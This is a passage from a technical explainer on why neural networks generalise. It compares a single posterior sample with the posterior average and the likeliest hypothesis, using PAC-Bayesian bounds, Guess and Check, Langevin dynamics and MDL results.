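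The formulas also depend on assumptions. Watanabe assumed that the loss is an analytic function of the weights, which is a strong form of smoothness, and that the model can represent the true distribution exactly. Hayashi and colleagues drop the second assumption but need a condition on how the losses of nearly optimal weights vary. The first assumption can fail for networks with the common ReLU units, which output zero for negative sums and the sum itself otherwise, because these units are not analytic.

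The formulas also require a large n. Skalse's example of a network that generalises has 500,000 weights and was trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits. The formula for ordinary models would give an excess of 500,000/(2 × 50,000) = 5 nats for the average, although guessing uniformly among the ten digits has a loss of only 2.3 nats. Either λ is far below d/2 for this network, or the large-n formula doesn't yet apply at n = 50,000.

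In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse argues more broadly that a low λ need not mean a simple function. The value of λ depends on how the model represents functions, and one can design a model that represents a complicated function in many more ways than a simple one. A commenter questioned Skalse's polynomial example but agreed that such models exist. Skalse concluded that the theory guarantees good predictions only relative to the model's own prior. We can therefore use the formulas for λ and ν to compare a sample with the average, but to explain why either does well on real data, we also need facts about the network's prior.

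### Multi-layer networks

Statistical physicists have obtained learning curves for larger networks by assuming that the target comes from the prior. In *Statistical physics of deep learning*, Barbier and colleagues studied networks with one or more hidden layers whose width is proportional to the number of inputs. The number of training examples is comparable to the number of weights. A random network, the target, generates noisy labels, and a second network with the same architecture learns from them. The learning procedure uses the distributions of the target's weights and of the noise, but not the weights themselves.

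The central quantity is the covariance K between the outputs of two independent posterior samples on a new input. Because the target is exchangeable with a sample, it has the same covariance with each of them, and the same output variance V. The squared errors above the noise are therefore

average: V − K

sample: 2(V − K).

The factor of two holds for every amount of data, even though the errors can change abruptly. With little data, the learner does no better than the network with quadratic units that best approximates the target, and its hidden units don't match those of the target. Beyond a critical amount of data, individual hidden units start to align with individual units of the target, which Barbier and colleagues call specialisation. Units with a stronger effect on the output align first, and layers near the input need less data than later ones. *Optimal generalisation and learning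 transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (2025) describes the two phases for a single hidden layer. All these transitions bring K closer to V, so they reduce a sample's error and the average's error in the same proportion.

Researchers also use the factor of two to save computation. Estimating the average directly requires many posterior samples, and in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) each takes on the order of 100 seconds on a graphics processor. Halving the error of one sample gives the average's error without the extra samples. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025) uses the same shortcut after subtracting the noise. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) derives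 the corresponding relation for networks with quadratic units, where the error is the squared distance between matrices built from the weights.

Simulations support the predicted curves, although part of the theory relies on the replica method and the assumption that the networks' outputs are jointly Gaussian. Barbier and colleagues tested this assumption with 300 inputs and found that a statistic of the joint distribution differed from its predicted value by 1.5% on average. The earlier work on a single hidden layer reported small but noticeable deviations near the transitions for some targets.

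Sampling from the posterior can be much harder than describing it. To measure the lowest achievable error, Barbier and colleagues started their sampler close to the target. They argue that, for many targets, the time a network needs to specialise without this help grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The samplers and the standard optimiser they tried often got stuck in solutions that hadn't specialised, particularly when the output weights took only a few discrete values. A network stuck in this way is not a sample from the full posterior, so the exact factor of two need not hold.

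### When the target does not come from the prior

The perceptron and multi-layer results all assume that the target is a network with the same architecture and weight distribution as the learner. They also describe the limit of very large networks, mostly with random Gaussian inputs. Barbier and colleagues extended the theory to correlated inputs and found good agreement on images of handwritten digits. Using real inputs doesn't remove the main assumption, because real labels need not come from a random network.

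For squared error, we can say exactly what changes without it. Write K for the covariance between two samples' outputs and V for the variance of one sample's output, as before, with outputs centred on zero. For any target, the expected error of a sample minus that of the average is

V − K.

This is the variance of the posterior's predictions, and the target doesn't appear in it. A bad match between the prior and the target adds the same amount to both errors, so it lowers their ratio but leaves the difference unchanged. The earlier posterior was split evenly between predictions of 10 and 20. If the right answer is 30, the average predicts 15, with a squared error of 225. A sample has a squared error of either 400 or 100, so its expected error is 250. The gap is 25, as it was when the target came from the posterior, but the sample is now only 11% worse than the average.

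## Why a single sample generalises: the total prior mass of the fitting functions

A sample that does nearly as well as the posterior average is still useless if the average is wrong half the time. To explain why trained networks work, we need a limit on the sample's error for one fixed target. Several such limits exist. They require the prior to give enough probability to the target, or to the functions that fit the training data, but don't depend on how it spreads the rest.

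### Counting mistakes

Suppose inputs arrive one at a time. Before each prediction we draw a fresh sample from the posterior given all the labels so far, and afterwards we see the right label. Let f* be the target, and keep track of the prior mass of the functions that agree with f* on every label so far. Each new label rules out some of them, and a fraction x of the mass survives. The fresh sample predicts correctly exactly when it is one of the survivors, so it errs with probability 1 − x. For every x between 0 and 1,

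1 − x ≤ ln(1/x).

The surviving fractions multiply, so their logarithms add up. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most ln(1/M), where M is the mass that remains at the end. Since f* itself always survives, M is at least P(f*), and

expected mistakes ≤ ln(1/P(f*)),

however long the sequence is.

In the two-input network, with OR as the target, the mass shrinks like this:

| Input | Right label | Mass before | Mass after | Chance of a mistake |
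|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 1 | 48/48 | 24/48 | 50% |
| (1,1) | 1 | 24/48 | 19/48 | 21% |
| (0,0) | 0 | 19/48 | 4/48 | 79% |
| (0,1) | 1 | 4/48 | 2/48 | 50% |

The expected number of mistakes is 2.0, and the limit is ln(48/2) = 3.2. For the target "always 1", which has prior probability 13/48, the same order of inputs gives 1.05 expected mistakes and a limit of 1.31.

The limit on expected mistakes is useful even for a very improbable target because it depends on the logarithm of the target's prior probability. A prior probability of 2^−1000 gives at most 693 expected mistakes, or an average error rate of at most about 1.4% over 50,000 images.

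The guarantee for the posterior average is a little weaker. Each error on a yes/no label removes at least half of the remaining mass, so the average makes at most log₂(1/P(f*)) errors, which is 1,000 for the same function.

### One sample for all predictions

If the examples come independently from one source, the chance of a mistake at each step equals the expected test error of a network sampled at that step. Over n steps, these errors average at most ln(1/P(f*))/n. So if we stop after a number of examples chosen uniformly at random from 0 to n − 1, and keep the network we have instead of redrawing it before each prediction, its expected test error is also at most ln(1/P(f*))/n. This doesn't bound the error of a network sampled after exactly n examples, and some samples can still be bad when the expected error is low.

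PAC-Bayesian theory closes both gaps. Maurer (2025), in *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures*, proved a bound for one function that we draw once and use for everything. Let p be its error on n independent training examples and q its test error. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training set and the draw,

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2√n/δ)] / n.

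When the function fits every example, p is zero and the left-hand side is −ln(1 − q), which is at least q. So

test error ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2√n/δ)] / n.

With n = 10,000, P(S) = e^−100 and δ = 0.05, the two logarithms are 100 and 8.3, and the test error is at most about 1.1%.

Functions with high test error rarely fit the training set by luck. A function with a test error of 1.1% fits 10,000 independent examples with probability 0.989^10,000, which is below e^−110. Averaged over training sets, all the functions with test errors above 1.1% together contribute less than e^−110 to the total prior mass of the fitting functions. If that total is e^−100, these functions typically make up less than a twenty-thousandth of it, so a posterior sample is very unlikely to be one of them.

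For functions that fit perfectly, the full proof takes only a few more steps:

1. Give a function with test error q the score (1 − q)^−n if it fits the training set and zero if it doesn't. Its chance of fitting is (1 − q)^n, so its average score over training sets is at most 1.
2. The average over the prior is then at most 1 as well.
3. A posterior draw is a prior draw restricted to the fitting functions, with their probabilities scaled up by 1/P(S). So P(S) × (1 − q)^−n, averaged over training sets and posterior draws, is also at most 1.
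4. A positive quantity with an average of at most 1 exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. Taking logarithms gives q ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(1/δ)] / n.

This version lacks the term with 2√n, which Maurer's bound needs for functions that make some training errors. Using this version lowers the limit in the example from 1.08% to 1.03%.

### Only the total counts

P(S) is the total prior probability of the fitting functions, and no step of the proof depends on how that total is divided among them. One function might have the whole e^−100, or 10^20 functions might have about 4 × 10^−64 each. The limit is 1.1% in both cases. A bound based on the sampled function's own prior probability would rise to about 1.5% in the second case, even though the total is the same.

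Maurer calls this a cooperative phenomenon that is puzzling at first, because the guarantee for one randomly chosen function improves when other functions also fit. For example, if only one of N equally probable functions fits, ln(1/P(S)) is ln N, which gives the textbook bound for choosing among N candidates. If K functions fit, it falls to ln N − ln K.

In weight space, P(S) is the total prior probability of the regions where the network fits. Wide regions contribute most to it, which supports the common belief that networks in wide, flat parts of the loss landscape generalise well. Critics of that belief have pointed out that changing the coordinates of weight space can make a wide region narrow while the network still computes the same functions. Maurer replies that the prior has to change coordinates too, so each region keeps its probability.

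### Guess and Check

Drawing random weights until a network fits is called Guess and Check. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) uses this procedure to prove that posterior samples generalise. The procedure is also the clearest way to see what P(S) measures.

Suppose we write down a long list of random networks before looking at the training data. Guess and Check returns the first network on the list that fits the data. This takes 1/P(S) tries on average, so in effect it chooses from about 1/P(S) candidates that we fixed in advance.

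The chance that a given candidate with a test error above ε fits n examples is at most e^−εn, so the chance that any of M such candidates in a finite list fits is at most M × e^−εn. This becomes small once n is somewhat larger than ln(M)/ε. For P(S) = e^−100 the list has about 3 × 10^43 entries, but the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, which is 100. A network with millions of weights can thus behave like a much smaller set of hypotheses, which *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) calls the effective hypothesis class.

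One complication is that the point where the search stops depends on the training data. A crude limit on the number of tries is enough to deal with it, because a constant factor in the length of the list adds only a constant to the logarithm. Buzaglo and colleagues arrive at the following guarantee for yes/no labels. If P(f*) is the probability that a random network computes the target, then a posterior sample has a test error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ whenever

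n > [ln(1/P(f*)) + 3 ln(2/δ)] / ε.

Since the target is one of the fitting functions, P(S) is at least P(f*), so this condition is enough for every training set size.

They also limit how much of the weight space that fits the training data generalises badly. With P(f*) = e^−100 and n = 10,000, as before, networks with a test error above 2% hold less than about a ten-millionth of the posterior probability for all but about one in ten million training sets. This is a proven case of the volume hypothesis, the claim that among weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill most of the volume. Pakman and colleagues object to treating that claim as a basic explanation, because whether a fitting network generalises depends on the target outside the training set, while the prior depends only on the network. They see the large volume as a consequence of simplicity bias.

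### Why a wide network can give a simple target enough mass

The guarantee is only useful if P(f*) isn't too small. Buzaglo and colleagues show that it isn't too small if a narrow network, the "teacher", computes the target. A wider network, the "student", can compute the same function with a great many settings of its weights, because most of them don't affect the output once its surplus units are off.

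They let each weight take one of Q values, including zero, and draw all the weights uniformly. Consider a student with d inputs, one layer of w hidden units and no biases, and a teacher with only t hidden units. The student computes the teacher's function if t of its units copy the teacher's incoming and outgoing weights and the other w − t units have outgoing weights of zero. The incoming weights of those other units can be anything. This fixes d × t + w weights, so

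P(f*) ≥ Q^−(d × t + w).

With 100 inputs, five hidden units in the teacher, 1,000 in the student and four possible values per weight, the exponent is 1,500 and ln(1/P(f*)) is at most 2,079. About 42,000 examples are enough for a test error of 5% with 95% confidence. A bound based on all 101,000 of the student's weights would require about 2.8 million.

Extra width constrains more weights in deeper networks. In a later layer, a unit that copies a teacher unit must have a weight of exactly zero on its connection from every surplus unit in the layer before it. Between two hidden layers of 1,000 units, copying a teacher with 50 units per layer fixes about 50,000 of the million weights. If each unit also has a scale factor that multiplies its incoming signal, a single zero can switch off the whole unit, and the count falls to about 4,500. Many real architectures have such scale factors, for instance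 as part of batch normalisation. Buzaglo and colleagues prove similar results for convolutional networks, where the number of channels takes the place of width.

It is much harder to say whether real data have a narrow teacher. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Buzaglo and colleagues calculated how small the teacher must be for the bound to match the error of standard networks. To match ResNet18's test error of about 30%, the teacher could have only an eighth of ResNet18's channels in each layer and about 241,000 weights. To match ResNet50's error of 25%, it could have only a twentieth of ResNet50's channels and about 159,000 weights. They could not check whether these teachers exist, since small networks are hard to train to their optimum. The condition looks demanding, because the teacher must label every image correctly and even the full-sized ResNet18 mislabels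 nearly a third of the test images.

Continuous weights need a different argument because exact copies of the teacher have probability zero. Buzaglo and colleagues prove a version for networks with one hidden layer, if every training example is some distance from the teacher's decision boundaries. With Gaussian inputs, that distance was close to the computer's numerical precision, so the result was no better than the one for discrete weights.

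### Random and noisy labels

Networks cannot generalise from random labels, and the bound does not predict that they will. Any fixed function fits n coin-flip labels with probability 2^−n, so the average of P(S) is exactly 2^−n for every prior. On average, ln(1/P(S)) is then at least 0.69n. Putting 0.69 into the form of the bound with −ln(1 − q) gives an error limit of 50%, which is no better than guessing.

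Labels with some noise fall in between. Suppose each yes/no label is flipped at random with probability 10%. For given inputs, the prior masses of all possible labellings add up to one, so no prior can give a high probability to most of the noise patterns. The entropy of the noise is 0.325 nats per label, so ln(1/P(S)) is on average at least 0.325n. Even under ideal conditions, the error bound for a network that fits every noisy label is therefore about 28% on equally noisy test labels, of which the true function would get 10% wrong.

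The guarantee improves if the network doesn't have to fit the noise. We can stop Guess and Check at the first network with a training error of at most 10%, and replace P(S) with the prior mass of all such networks. If that mass is e^−100 and n is 10,000, Maurer's formula gives a test error of at most 15%. That is five percentage points above the 10% training error, compared with 1.1 points for a perfect fit at the same mass. Buzaglo and colleagues describe the same effect in terms of data. With noise, the number of examples needed grows with the square of 1/ε, where ε is the error allowed above the noise.

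A posterior sample can generalise well even when P(S) is small. For example, a prior might cover just two functions, one that always outputs 0 and a target with a prior probability of e^−20,000. One training example on which they differ rules out the constant function, so a posterior sample makes no errors. With 10,000 examples, the bound still allows a test error of 86%. The bound must hold for every prior with the same P(S), including priors that spread the rest of their mass over many functions that could fit the training data by luck. Maurer lists finding lower bounds on the error as future work.

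### Limits from noisy training

Using the bound on a real network requires a value for P(S). Maurer got the figure of e^−100 by working backwards from the error on handwritten digits. With 10,000 training images, an error of about 1% would match a prior mass of roughly that size for the functions with almost no training error. Counting how often random networks fit can't confirm the figure, because Guess and Check would take around 10^27 years at a billion networks per second. Experiments with Guess and Check have used at most a few dozen training examples.

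Langevin dynamics can avoid this problem. It is gradient descent with Gaussian noise added to every step. The inverse temperature β sets the amount of noise, and a higher β means less noise. If it runs for long enough, it produces each weight setting with a probability proportional to its prior probability times e^(−β × training loss). When the training loss is the logarithmic loss averaged over n examples, β = n gives the ordinary posterior.

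Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics*, found a limit that needs no estimate of P(S). Training starts from the prior, and a version of the second law of thermodynamics states that the distribution of the weights never moves further from its long-run form. "Further" refers to relative entropy, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It follows that the relative entropy between the current distribution and the prior never exceeds β × L₀, where L₀ is the average loss before training. For an exact posterior over fitting functions this relative entropy is ln(1/P(S)), so β × L₀ can take its place. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training set,

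mean test error − mean training error ≤ √([β × L₀ + ln(1/δ)] / (2n)).

The means are over runs of the noisy training. The limit holds at every moment of training and doesn't depend on the number of weights. It requires either a mild penalty on large weights or hard caps on their size, and whichever is used must match the initial distribution.

Harel and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, which they divided into two groups of five:

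| β | Training error | Test error | Limit on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15n | 5.0% | 4.9% | 23.4% |
| 0.4n | 2.8% | 3.6% | 38.1% |
| n | 1.6% | 2.8% | 60.3% |
| 2n | 0.9% | 2.6% | 85.3% |
| No noise | 0.01% | 2.3% | None |

At β = 0.4n, the guaranteed upper limit on the mean test error is 41%, while the measured error was 3.6%. From β = n upwards, the limit is too high to be useful for yes/no labels, although the networks had their lowest test errors there. The formula uses almost no information about the data, so it gives the same limit for random labels as for real ones. At low noise, a large network can fit both kinds of labels, so a limit that is the same for both cannot be informative.

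### Estimating the mass from training errors

Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2026), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, bring the data back in through an identity from statistical physics. Let Z(β) be the prior average of e^(−β × training error). At β = 0 it equals 1. As β grows, only the functions that fit keep any weight, and Z(β) approaches P(S). The slope of −ln Z(β) at each β is the mean training error at that noise level. Therefore

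ln(1/P(S)) = the area under the curve of mean training error against β.

We can in principle measure a prior mass like e^−100 without ever finding a fitting network by chance. We train at a series of noise levels and add up the training errors to estimate the area under the curve of error against β. If the labels follow a pattern that the prior favours, the error falls while the noise is still strong, and the area stays small. With 8,000 MNIST images in two groups, the mean training error fell from 50% at β = 0 to 17% at β = 500 and 10% at β = 1,000. With random labels, the error falls much more slowly.

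Maurer and colleagues trained the networks in the next table on either the same 8,000 examples or 8,000 from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs that they divided into animals and vehicles. They used β = 64,000, or 8n. The bound applies to the expected error of a randomly drawn network.

| Data and network | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two hidden layers | 5.0% | 8.6% |
| MNIST, three hidden layers | 5.5% | 13.1% |
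| MNIST, LeNet-5 (convolutional) | 3.2% | 3.8% |
| CIFAR-10, two hidden layers | 17.2% | 22.7% |
| CIFAR-10, three hidden layers | 17.8% | 28.1% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 (convolutional) | 9.0% | 20.3% |

These bounds are far closer to the measured errors than those of Harel and colleagues. On the full ten-class MNIST task, these bounds were looser, at 20.3% for a convolutional network with a test error of 1.8%. The bounds computed for single draws also behaved well, but they fluctuated more and have weaker theoretical support.

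None of the figures is a strict guarantee, because the identity requires exact samples at every noise level. Known convergence results would require step sizes of around 10^−7 or smaller, but the experiments used 0.005 and 0.01. Maurer and colleagues correct for this with random labels, for which the true test error is 50%. They find the smallest factor that, multiplied by the area for random labels, gives a bound of at least 50%, then multiply the area for the real labels by the same factor. This assumes that the sampling errors distort both areas in the same proportion. They sketch an argument for this assumption in linear regression, and the resulting bounds held in every experiment.

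The factor was 0.77 for the MNIST network with two hidden layers, and it hardly changed between random seeds. For LeNet-5 it was 0.08, so the closest bound in the table uses only 8% of the measured area, and its validity depends almost entirely on the correction.

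## What similar prior probabilities change

The guarantees based on P(S) are the same however that total is divided among the fitting functions. The division affects the gap between a sample and the average, but equal shares don't make the gap small and can even make it as large as possible.

Suppose four functions fit the training data and have equal prior probability, and the target is one of them, drawn from the posterior. Divide the new inputs into four equally large groups. Each function outputs 0 on a different group and 1 everywhere else. On every input, at least three of the four functions output 1, so the average predicts 1 everywhere and is wrong only on the target's group, which is 25% of the inputs. A function sampled from the posterior is the target a quarter of the time. Otherwise it is wrong on two groups, its own and the target's, which make up 50% of the inputs, so its expected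 error is 3/4 × 50% = 37.5%. The difference of 12.5 percentage points is the largest possible for yes/no labels when the target is drawn from the posterior.

The gap shrinks as one function takes more of the probability from the others:

| Posterior probabilities | Likeliest function's error | Average's error | Sample's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 37.5% | 25% | 37.5% |
| 40%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 30% | 25% | 36% |
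| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 15% | 15% | 24% |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.9% |

Similar prior probabilities can't by themselves explain why a single sample does nearly as well as the posterior average. The difference in performance depends on whether one function has most of the posterior probability and, if none does, on how often the functions give different outputs on new inputs.

### One dominant function, or many that agree

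Suppose one function has 99% of the posterior probability. With yes/no labels, the average gives the same answer as this function on every input, because all the other functions together have only 1% of the weight. A sample is this function 99% of the time, so its expected error is within one percentage point of the error of the other two methods. All three methods therefore give nearly the same results, although the probabilities are very unequal. If the dominant function is wrong on 30% of new inputs, the average is also wrong on 30%, and a sample is wrong on about 30% in expectation.

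A steep prior doesn't guarantee that one function dominates the posterior, because the number of fitting functions at each level of probability also matters. Suppose one fitting function has a prior probability of 2^−20 and every other fitting function has 2^−40. The first is about a million times as probable as any of the others, but if there are 2^20 others, their total probability equals that of the first, and a sample from the posterior is one of them half the time.

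One sampled function can also have almost the same error as the posterior average when many functions are equally probable. Suppose the training data determine the yes/no labels of all but 66 of 10,000 test images, and the posterior gives the same probability to every way of labelling those 66. There are then 2^66 (about 7 × 10^19) fitting functions. A sampled function gets about 33 images wrong, an error of 0.33%. The average gives both labels equal probability on each of the 66 images, so its predictions there are no better than chance and its expected error is the same.

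The reason is that the functions agree on almost everything. On any input, let m be the posterior probability of the less probable answer. A sample differs from the average with probability m, while two samples disagree with probability 2m(1 − m), which is at least m. So for any target,

difference between the sample's and the average's error ≤ disagreement.

If two samples disagree on 1% of new inputs, using one sample instead of the average lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point. This is true whether or not the fitting functions have equal prior probabilities, and it doesn't require the target to come from the prior.

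The remaining case is functions that have similar probabilities but often disagree, like the four at the start. Wilson and Izmailov expect modern networks to be in this situation. If they are right, similar probabilities are a reason to average over functions rather than rely on one sample.

### Equal probability for every possible function

If the prior gives every possible function the same probability, the gap between one sample and the average disappears, but only because both perform at chance. With yes/no labels and 10,000 test images, exactly half of the fitting functions output 1 on any given image. The average is therefore tied on every image, and a sample is equally likely to be right or wrong. Both have an expected error of 50%, whatever the target is.

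Almost every fitting function is about as bad as guessing, so drawing a good one by luck is very unlikely. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that a count of independent coin flips is far from its mean. By this bound, the chance that a sampled function's error is below 45% is less than e^−50.

This is a simple case of the no-free-lunch results, which state that no learning method does better than any other when all possible functions count equally. Sterkenburg cautions that precise versions must specify the learning problem and what counts as success, and that free lunches may exist if the specification is weak enough. For example, some methods predict nearly as well as the best of 1,024 given rules on every sequence of labels, although this is a modest achievement if all of the rules are wrong half the time.

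A flat prior can still work very well if it excludes all but a small enough set of functions. Suppose the prior gives equal probability to 2^100 functions and none to the rest. Then ln(1/P(f*)) is 69 for every target f* in the set, and 10,000 independent examples limit a sample's test error to about 0.7%. If a flat prior instead covers all 2^20,000 ways of labelling 20,000 images, ln(1/P(f*)) is 13,863 and the limit is useless.

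### 1,024 equally probable hypotheses

Similar prior probabilities matter much more for picking the most likely function than for sampling one. For example, a learner might have 1,024 hypotheses with equal prior probability and a sequence of 1,023 inputs. One hypothesis is true. Each of the others is wrong on exactly one input, the first on input 1, the second on input 2, and so on. After each prediction, the learner sees the correct label, which rules out the hypothesis that was wrong on that input.

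Before step t, there are 1,025 − t hypotheses left, and one of them is about to err. They are all equally probable, so a tie-breaking rule has to decide which one to use as the likeliest. With the worst luck, the rule always chooses the one about to err, which leads to 1,023 mistakes. A sample that we redraw at each step is the erring hypothesis with probability 1/(1,025 − t), so its expected number of mistakes is

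1/1,024 + 1/1,023 + … + 1/2 ≈ 6.5.

The majority vote is right as long as at least three hypotheses are left, because only one of them is wrong at a time. At the last step, the true hypothesis is tied with one false one, so the prediction is a guess. The expected number of mistakes for the majority vote is therefore 0.5.

| Step | Hypotheses left | Likeliest, unlucky ties: chance of a mistake | Sample: chance of a mistake | Vote: chance of a mistake |
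|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 100% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 512 | 513 | 100% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 25 | 100% | 4% | 0% |
| 1,023 | 2 | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The sample makes most of its mistakes late, with 0.7 expected in the first 512 steps and 3.1 in the last 31. Its expected total is close to the general limit of ln(1/P(f*)) = ln 1,024 = 6.9. The vote does far better than its own limit of log₂ 1,024 = 10, because the false hypotheses err at different times.

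The same result holds when the prior probabilities are only nearly equal. Suppose we order the false hypotheses by when they err, put the true hypothesis last, and make each hypothesis 0.01% more probable than the next. The first hypothesis then has a prior 11% higher than the true one's. The likeliest remaining hypothesis is always the one about to err, so predicting with it still leads to 1,023 mistakes, while sampling leads to at most 7.0 in expectation. If the priors are exactly equal and we break ties at random, picking the likeliest hypothesis is the same as sampling, and the expected number of mistakes falls to 6.5.

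Unequal priors can make a sample do better or much worse on the same sequence:

| Prior | Likeliest, unlucky ties | Sample | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1,023 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Half on the true hypothesis, the rest shared equally | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Each false hypothesis twice as probable as the next, the true one tied with the last | 1,023 | 511.5 | 511.5 |

If all N hypotheses have equal prior probability, a sample's expected number of mistakes is at most ln N, whichever hypothesis is true. Any other prior gives at least one hypothesis a probability below 1/N, and the limit is higher if that hypothesis is true. With the doubling prior in the last row, the limit is 709 instead of 6.9. But when the prior favours the true hypothesis, as in the second row, a sample does better than it would with equal probabilities.

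### When the inputs come in random order

The 1,023 mistakes require a very unfortunate order of inputs. At every step, the next input is exactly the one on which the chosen hypothesis is wrong. If the same inputs come in random order, the tie-breaking rule can't anticipate the next one. Even a rule that always chooses a false hypothesis then errs only with probability 1/k when k inputs are left. Its expected number of mistakes is

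1/1,023 + 1/1,022 + … + 1 ≈ 7.5,

only one more than for a sample.

Ordinary training also chooses a function once and keeps it, instead of choosing again after every input. Suppose we shuffle the inputs and train on 512 of them. Each remaining false hypothesis is wrong on one of the other 511 inputs, so the most likely hypothesis has an error of at most 0.2%. A sampled hypothesis has nearly the same expected error, and the vote makes no mistakes.

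More generally, independent training examples limit the test error of the most probable function that fits them. Its prior probability is at least as high as the target's, P(f*), because the target also fits. At most 1/P(f*) functions can have a prior probability that high, since probabilities add up to no more than one. The textbook bound for choosing among N candidates therefore applies with N = 1/P(f*). With n examples, the test error is at most ln(1/P(f*))/n, plus a small term that depends on the confidence level.

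However, the likeliest function doesn't benefit from the combined probability of the other fitting functions. If the target has a prior probability of e^−1000 but the fitting functions together have e^−100, then with 10,000 examples the error limit is about 10% for the likeliest function and 1% for a sample. The limits can differ this much only if there are very many fitting functions and each has a small share of their total probability. This can happen when many functions have similar small probabilities, so the similarity gives sampling an advantage over picking the likeliest function, even with independent data.

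### Solomonoff induction and the shortest program

For sequences in general, predicting with the most probable hypothesis can do exponentially worse than averaging over all hypotheses. *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction* (Poland and Hutter, 2004) compares these two ways of predicting the next symbol of a sequence. Solomonoff induction averages over all hypotheses. Minimum description length (MDL) prediction uses the hypothesis with the shortest total description, which is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis plus the number needed to encode the data with its help. A description length is minus the logarithm of a probability, so the hypothesis with the shortest total description is also the most probable one.

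Their measure of error is the squared difference between the predicted and the true probability of each symbol, added up over all symbols and all steps. If w is the prior probability of the true hypothesis, the expected total is at most

average: ln(1/w)

shortest description: 1/w + ln(1/w).

In Solomonoff induction, a rule that needs 1,000 bits has a prior probability of about 2^−1000. The limit on the total error is then 693 for the average and about 10^301 for the shortest description.

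When the hypotheses make definite predictions, each mistake by the likeliest hypothesis rules that hypothesis out. Its prior probability must be at least w, because otherwise the true hypothesis would have been likelier. Fewer than 1/w false hypotheses can have prior probabilities that large, so there are fewer than 1/w mistakes. The number of mistakes can come close to 1/w only if nearly all of the prior is on false hypotheses with probabilities close to w, so similar prior probabilities are the worst case for picking the likeliest hypothesis.

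Poland and Hutter use a case of this kind to show that their limit can't be improved by more than a constant factor. The true sequence is all ones. Each of the N − 1 false hypotheses predicts ones up to its own step and zeros from then on, and all N hypotheses have equal weight. The predictor covered by the limit compares the shortest description of the data followed by a 0 with the shortest description of the data followed by a 1. These are equally short until the data rule out the last false hypothesis, so until then the predictor gives each symbol a probability of one half. With N = 1,024, its total squared error is 511.5, while the average's is 1.3.

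The two methods may differ less than this in practice. Poland and Hutter note that the methods' errors behave similarly under further assumptions, such as independent data and a reasonable prior. They also describe fitting a neural network with a penalty against overfitting as an approximate search for the shortest description. On the Oxford account, training produces a random draw from the posterior, so the expected number of mistakes has the logarithmic limit when the hypotheses make definite predictions.

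Kaarel's objection to using only the simplest program, in the chat by Lucius and colleagues, is therefore well founded for sequences in general but applies much less to a random draw.

### A limit for networks on any sequence of inputs

Bushnaq derived a similar limit for the posterior average of neural networks. It makes no assumption about how the inputs arise, so they need not be independent or come from a single source. The networks output probabilities for yes/no labels, and the prior is uniform over a box of weight settings. We can choose any network in the box as a reference. Let C be minus the base-2 logarithm of the fraction of the box in which the networks closely match the reference, meaning that the logarithms of their output probabilities differ from its own by at most ε on every possible input. The average's expected logarithmic loss over N predictions, in bits, then satisfies

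average's total loss ≤ C + N × ε + reference network's total loss.

The proof follows the average as it updates on each label:

1. Multiply together the probabilities that the average gave to all the labels. By Bayes' rule, the product equals the prior average of the corresponding products for the individual networks.
2. Drop every network outside the matching region. This can only lower the prior average.
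3. Each network inside the region has a product at least 2^(−N × ε) times the reference's, and the region is a fraction 2^−C of the box. Taking logarithms gives the limit.

Suppose C is 1,000 bits, ε is 0.001, and the reference network loses 0.01 bits per label. Over 50,000 predictions, the average loses at most 1,000 + 50 + 500 = 1,550 bits, or 0.031 bits per label. A smaller ε lowers the 50-bit term but also shrinks the matching region, which raises C. If we know some inputs will never occur, we can ignore them when defining the region, and C may fall.

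The limit depends only on the share of weight space that closely matches the reference, so the prior probabilities of functions don't have to be similar. In a comment under *Proof idea* (2025), Bushnaq's earlier sketch of the argument, a reader made the related point that limits of the form ln(1/w) hold for any prior that gives the true hypothesis some weight. The reader added that a link to simplicity requires a separate choice of prior weights. Bushnaq replied that for recurrent networks, which feed their output back in as input, a uniform prior over the network's weights already provides this link. Such a network can run a stored program, and a shorter program leaves more of the network's weights free.

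When the weights are continuous, any single exact setting has probability zero, so the proof has to use a region of settings around it, and the limit grows with the amount of data. For ordinary models with d weights and n examples, the growing term is (d/2) × ln(n/(2π)) nats. With 100 weights and 50,000 examples, this is 449 nats, or about 0.009 nats per example.

Bushnaq's limit doesn't apply to a single sampled network under logarithmic loss, because a few confidently wrong functions can make the sampled network's expected loss exceed the posterior average's by any amount.

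A bound on mistakes does carry over if we redraw the network before each prediction. Suppose we choose the network's answer at random according to its output probabilities. The answer is then right with exactly the probability p that the average gives to the right label. The chance of a mistake, 1 − p, is at most −ln p, or 0.69 times the average's loss in bits, so the expected number of mistakes is at most 0.69 times Bushnaq's limit. If the network always gives its more probable answer instead, every mistake means that it gave the right label a probability of at most one half, which doubles the factor to 1.39. In the numerical example, the redrawn network makes mistakes on at most 2.1% of the predictions if it answers at random, and 4.3% if it always gives its more probable answer.

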